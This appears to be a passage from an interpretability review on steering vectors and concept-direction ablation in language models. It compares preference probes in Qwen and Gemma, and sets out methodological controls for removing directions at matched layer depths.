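A direction can pass every test described so far without affecting the model's behaviour. Gilg and colleagues' probe for the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B predicted preferences with a correlation of 0.946, higher than the Gemma probe's at the layer where steering worked best. But steering along it changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, though forty times as much steering also had no clear effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors from different datasets in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering had no effect in that model.

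Removing the preference direction from Gemma at layer 23, where steering worked best, left about 98–99% of choices unchanged. Steering along the direction could therefore change choices even though the direction wasn't necessary for making them, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. Removing random directions changed more choices, which is hard to explain because a random direction in a 5,376-dimensional space normally accounts for very little of an activation.

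Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two ways to remove a concept direction. The first removes it from the steering vector before adding that vector, which tests whether the vector's effect depends on the direction. The second removes it from the model's activations at every layer and token, which tests whether the output depends on it. Both require estimating the direction separately for each layer, because a fixed vector would miss a concept whose direction changes between layers.

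The depth of the intervention also matters. Henry found that in 69% of cases, removing concept directions just after the zones in which they form reduced the final separation more than removing them at the layer where separation peaked. But later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared layers at matched depths, the figure fell to 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance. A fair comparison between two layers therefore needs both control layers at the same depth and random directions as controls.
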